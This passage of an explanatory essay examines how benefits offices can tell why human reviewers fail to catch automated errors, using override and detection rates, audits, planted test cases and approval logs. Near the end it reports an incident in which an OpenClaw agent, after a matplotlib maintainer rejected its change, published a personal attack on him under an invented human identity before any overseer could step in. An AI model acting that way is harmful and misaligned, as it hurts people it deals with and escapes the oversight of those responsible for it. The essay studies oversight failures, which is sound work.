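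Other recommendations, to publish the tribunal's rulings and to give officials a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, might each have ended the scheme in 2017, but by the end of January that year almost 100,000 people already had debts based on averaged income. The government has accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

Training staff about automation bias would not have stopped the scheme. An officer who carefully checked the $5,850 debt in the example would have found the arithmetic correct. Staff ran a manual version from July 2015, before the online system was ready, and still used averaging when people did not reply. In 2017 Tudge added a manual step before the system could average someone's income, yet averaging still played a part in roughly 52% to 66% of debts over the following three financial years. Human involvement would have protected recipients only if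 officers had gone back to asking employers for fortnightly pay records, and the scheme's promised savings depended on not paying officers to do that.

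## How to tell which failure is at work

A tribunal can learn a lot about one refusal by questioning the caseworker who signed it, but a benefits office that wants to prevent future wrong refusals has to start from its records. Those records may look the same whatever went wrong, because caseworkers will approve nearly everything the system recommends whether they plan to blame it, over-rely on it, don't know the criteria or have no time to read the file. Careful caseworkers will also approve nearly everything if the system is nearly always right.

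### What an override rate leaves out

In a hypothetical office, a system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 400 are wrong. Caseworkers override 100 of them, of which 60 were wrong and 40 were right.

- They caught 60 of the 400 wrong recommendations, a detection rate of 15%.
- They mistakenly overrode 40 of the 9,600 right ones, or about 0.4%.
- There are still 380 wrong decisions, because caseworkers accepted 340 wrong recommendations and rejected 40 right ones.

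Without caseworkers, there would have been 400 wrong decisions, so their work reduced the total by only 20. The 1% override rate does not measure this reduction, because the same rate can occur with very different results.

| Wrong recommendations among the 100 overrides | Detection rate | Right recommendations overridden | Wrong decisions remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 0 | 300 |
| 60 | 15% | 40 | 380 |
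| 4 (about what random overrides would catch) | 1% | 96 | 492 |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI models that write and test software, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. In the example, if 4% of recommendations are wrong and caseworkers override only 1%, at least 300 errors got through. But if caseworkers had overridden 4%, the two rates would match even if every override was a mistake. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar point about high correction rates and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

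*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also holds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it, and Caputo would treat a record without overrides as evidence of this. Whether they are right depends on how many errors the operator has encountered. If 4% of recommendations are wrong, a caseworker who handles 100 of them has about a 2% chance of never encountering an error. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is about 90%.

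Even the detection rate does not show whether caseworkers failed to see the errors or saw them and hesitated. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers evidence until they have enough to justify acting. The result depends on how well the person can tell wrong recommendations from right ones and how much evidence they want before overriding one. Under the standard mathematical model, the caseworkers in the example are fairly good at telling wrong recommendations from right ones but override only when they are very sure. With the same ability, they would catch nearly half of the errors if they were willing to override 5% of the right recommendations. If an office demands a long justification for every override, its caseworkers may therefore be letting errors through because they are too cautious, rather than because they are inattentive.

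In the model, caseworkers look at every file. But a caseworker who read 15% of the files properly and signed the rest unread could also catch about 60 errors.

### Changing the caseworkers' conditions

The office can look for the cause by changing how caseworkers work and seeing whether detection rises.

| What the office changes | What to suspect if detection rises | What else the change may do |
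|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers judge the file before they see the recommendation | Over-reliance | Make them spend longer on each file |
| Caseworkers must apply each written criterion | Criteria disengagement | Draw their attention to evidence they would have skipped |
| Each decision carries a caseworker's name and reasons | Strategic behaviour, such as knowingly signing a wrong refusal because the system will take the blame | Make honest caseworkers more careful |
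| Caseworkers get more time, or authority to override without permission | Lack of capacity | Give people who over-rely on the system more chance to notice errors |

The last column shows why the results can overlap. Students in a flight simulation made fewer errors when researchers held them accountable, although they had not been trying to shift blame. If detection in the benefits office rises once decisions carry names, some caseworkers may have been hiding behind the system, or all of them may be checking harder. A change that has no effect can also mislead. Judging heart sounds before seeing the AI's advice did not help doctors and medical students classify them, even though their accuracy fell as that advice got worse.

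One cause can also hide another. Suppose caseworkers have three minutes for a check that takes 12. If the office asked them to judge each case before seeing the automated decision, they might still catch only 15% of errors, because three minutes is too short to reach a sound judgement. The office would then wrongly rule out over-reliance. If it allowed 12 minutes, detection might rise to 40%, and then to 70% once caseworkers also judged first, because lack of time and over-reliance had both been causing them to miss errors.

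It therefore makes sense to test capacity first. The office controls the caseload, so this order also keeps it from blaming staff for a failure it caused. The criteria should come next, because a caseworker who judges independently but applies the wrong criteria will still get cases wrong. Then the office can try having caseworkers judge each case before they see the automated decision. Adding caseworkers' names to decisions should come last, because once people feel watched, every later test measures how they behave under observation. If the office suspects that someone is deliberately hiding mistakes, it should secure the existing records before it announces any test.

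Comparing this month's detection rate with last month's could mislead the office, since the applications may have changed. The office would do better to assign caseworkers at random to the old and new conditions and run both at the same time. It would still need many errors to tell a real improvement from chance. If each group received 200 wrong recommendations, a rise from 15% to 20% would mean catching 40 errors instead of 30, a difference that chance could easily produce. A rise to 30%, or 60 errors, would be much harder to explain by chance.

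Gaube and colleagues' conditions for successful oversight suggest a sequence of questions about a single refusal. Were the payslips available? Did the caseworker notice the duplicate wage and understand what it meant? Did the caseworker have the authority and skill to override the refusal, and was an override practical? If the payslips were never in the file, the office failed to supply the information. If the caseworker noticed and understood the duplicate, could have acted and still signed the refusal, the failure was a choice. The caseworker may not have been trying to shift blame, however, because some organisations set productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

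### Random audits

The office cannot calculate the detection rate until it knows which recommendations were wrong. Appeals are a poor guide because, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes, people may not object if they don't know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them.

In a random audit, experienced staff reassess a sample of decisions without seeing what the system or the first caseworker concluded. In the example, they might examine all 100 overrides and 500 of the 9,900 approvals, and would expect to find about 17 wrong approvals. Allowing for chance, they would estimate between roughly 210 and 530 missed errors in total, and a detection rate between about 10% and 22%. These ranges are narrow enough to reveal a serious problem but too wide to show a modest improvement.

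The auditors must also agree on what counts as an error. In a pilot study reported in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators rated the same 50 apparent errors from an experiment on hospital oversight. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and only 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. Auditors in the benefits office would probably agree about a wage entered twice, but they might disagree about whether an applicant has "sufficient need". Two of them should assess some of the same files so that the office can see how reliable its answer key is.

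### Planted errors

If the office plants errors, it knows the right answers in advance and can directly measure how often caseworkers catch the errors. It can also plant different kinds of error to distinguish between causes of failure. Caseworkers who catch a wage entered twice but miss a refusal that ignores the applicant's illness may be reading the files without knowing the criteria.

American airports have tested screeners with planted threats on a large scale. According to *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, software adds fake guns or explosives to X-ray images of real passengers' bags. Screeners who find fewer than a target share in a month must take extra training. Screeners judge images rather than a system's recommendations, but a benefits office could run the same kind of test.

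The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, also tests screeners by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items. Local staff organise these tests. In 2015 the agency had a contractor run the same kind of test at 40 airports to check the local results. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, which suggested that the earlier pass rates had been too high. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise. The gap between the local and contractor results narrowed after the agency discussed the results with local managers.

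Another problem was that nearly 14% of airports reported no results from the projected images in the 2013 fiscal year. The TSA said some of the data was missing because new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software, so staff had switched the tests off. A benefits office could likewise lose its measurements when it replaces its case-management system.

A forensic laboratory in Houston has been more successful at keeping its tests secret. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division invents suspects, prepares evidence such as blood samples with a known alcohol content, and submits it through the police property room like any other case. Between 2015 and 2018, the division submitted 973 test cases. Analysts completed 901 and identified only 51 as tests, though some may have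 recognised others without saying so.

Secrecy matters because people may work differently when they know someone is testing them. *Blind testing in firearms* adds that announced tests often differ from normal casework in packaging and paperwork, and may make analysts look more accurate than they are. A 1977 study cited by Hundl and colleagues found more errors, both missed and false matches, when laboratories did not know which samples were tests.

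Planting errors also raises ethical problems. If the office altered a real applicant's recommendation and the caseworker missed the change, the applicant could lose their home. Fictional applicants avoid this, but the office still has to keep their records out of other systems. The Houston laboratory entered volunteers' fingerprints in a local database under false names. It used them only in property and other nonviolent cases, because its procedures did not send those prints to the state or federal databases. A separate internal check kept test DNA profiles out of the national database. The benefits office would have to keep invented applicants out of its payment system and fraud registers.

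The tests also take up time that real applicants need, and they deceive staff. The office could reduce the deception by telling caseworkers that it plants errors, without saying which files contain them. If it punishes everyone who misses one, caseworkers have a reason to warn each other. Individual punishment is also unfair when each caseworker is tested on only a few planted errors. A caseworker who catches half of all errors in the long run still has about a 17% chance of catching three or fewer out of ten.

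Planted errors may also raise the detection rate above what it was before the test, by making reviewers more alert. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends them partly for that reason, and the TSA uses projected images for the same purpose. Planted errors can also be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so the office should compare them with the errors its audits find.

*Human review*, guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, suggests a related option, which is to run "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The guidance does not report how well this works.

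### Approval logs

A log of when each caseworker opened a file, which documents they viewed and when they signed can narrow down the causes without deceiving anyone. Caputo suggests looking for officials who approve recommendations faster than they could check them. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, a caseworker who approves most files in 20 seconds is not properly checking those files. But the log does not show whether the caseworker trusted the system, had a queue to clear or didn't care.

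Average times can mislead. A caseworker who spends 12 minutes on 15% of files and one minute on each of the rest averages about 2 minutes 40 seconds, the same as a caseworker who spends 2 minutes 40 seconds on every file. The first is choosing which files to read, and the office could ask how they choose, while the second may be working to a quota.

The office should also examine approvals and refusals separately. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which looks at recruitment, describes a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate may be rejected with one click because of a low automated score. Averaging across both kinds of decision would make the rejections look more careful than they were.

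The length of a review is weak evidence of care, because a caseworker may leave a file open during lunch. Whether the caseworker opened the payslips is better evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise suggest tracking how people check outputs, since people who rely heavily on outputs but rarely check them may be over-relying on them, even when the usual measures show no problem.

Agreement is hard to interpret because a caseworker who agrees with the system may have reached the same conclusion independently. If caseworkers record a judgement before they see the recommendation, the office can calculate the "switch fraction", which is the share of disagreements in which they change their answer to match the system's. It should calculate this separately for right and wrong recommendations. A caseworker who switches in 80% of disagreements when the system is right and 20% when it is wrong is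 using the advice well, but one who switches in 80% of disagreements in both cases is not telling good advice from bad.

### Stated reasons and actual ones

A log shows what a caseworker did. The file may give a reason, but the caseworker may have found that reason after making the decision. For AI systems, Caputo proposes first checking that the evidence cited in an explanation exists, then testing whether the system behaves in similar cases as the explanation implies.

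The office could test caseworkers in the same way. It could prepare two fictional files that are identical except that one applicant scores 55 and the other 65, and give each caseworker one of them at random. If most caseworkers refuse the first applicant and approve the second, the score is causing the difference. If those who refused wrote that the medical evidence was too weak, their stated reason cannot be the whole explanation, because both files contained the same medical evidence. Herdağdelen and colleagues similarly used a coin flip to decide which option an AI agent would favour.

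This comparison can show that a reason is false, but not whether the caseworker knew it was false. The caseworker may have read the medical letter less charitably because of the score and sincerely believe that the letter was the problem. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as a message to a colleague or an earlier note in which the caseworker called the illness serious.

### The 20 diagnostic questions

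The diagnostic questions that Nguyen and colleagues drew from their 20 conditions are a quicker way to start. An auditor, regulator or organisation can answer them from a system's documents. A "no" suggests that the corresponding condition is present and calls for a closer look. Nguyen and colleagues applied the questions to the AI agent OpenClaw, using its public documentation, an independent security analysis and one person's account of an incident.

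In that incident, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer, faster than any human overseer could have stepped in. The agent had an invented human identity, with a blog and social media account, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who had set up the agent. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments took the agent's side.

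Nguyen and colleagues detected 17 of the 20 conditions. Four of the questions directly concern the failures a benefits office would want to tell apart.

| What the question asks | Answer for OpenClaw | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Does accountability stay with the responsible actor? | No | The licence disclaims liability, and default settings reduce the operator's involvement |
| Do people use their own judgement instead of deferring to the system? | Automation bias not detected | The design removes the human from the loop |
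| Do the people who build or run the system engage with the standards? | No | There are no compliance requirements, and many plugins have vulnerabilities |
| Can the formally responsible person intervene? | No | There is no central off switch, and users' rights under the licence are irrevocable |

The other two undetected conditions were putting profit ahead of accountability and arguing that the system is too complex to govern. Conditions are labelled "not detected" rather than "absent" because they may exist without leaving a trace in three public sources.

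Nobody was reviewing the agent's posts, so automation bias could not have led a reviewer to approve a bad one. But the operator had decided to let the agent act alone, and Ibrahim and colleagues count inappropriate delegation as a form of over-reliance. Under their definition, the operator may have over-relied on the agent before it wrote anything. The documents do not show what the operator believed about the agent's abilities.

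Some of the other answers are also debatable. For example, OpenClaw's disclaimer comes from the MIT licence, a standard text that many open-source projects use, so it is weak evidence that anyone meant to shift blame.

One case can show that the questions are usable and draw attention to things an auditor might overlook, such as an agent that is the only visible actor, but not how often the answers are right. Nguyen and colleagues chose OpenClaw as the most autonomous AI agent with public documentation, and acknowledge that this may partly explain the high count. To find out whether the questions raise false alarms, researchers would also have to apply them to well-run systems and have several people answer them independently.

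The total is also a poor measure of how bad a system is. Some of the questions are about whether the AI system is a legal person, has the characteristics of a natural person, or can understand and learn from consequences. The answers would presumably also be "no" for the benefits office's matching software, no matter how well the office supervised it.

The questions cannot replace the tests either. If the benefits office asked whether its caseworkers use their own judgement, it might learn that they don't, but not whether this is because they trust the system, have only three minutes per file or expect the system to be blamed for errors. To find out, the office would still have to change the caseload, the screen or the signature and count how many planted errors the caseworkers catch.
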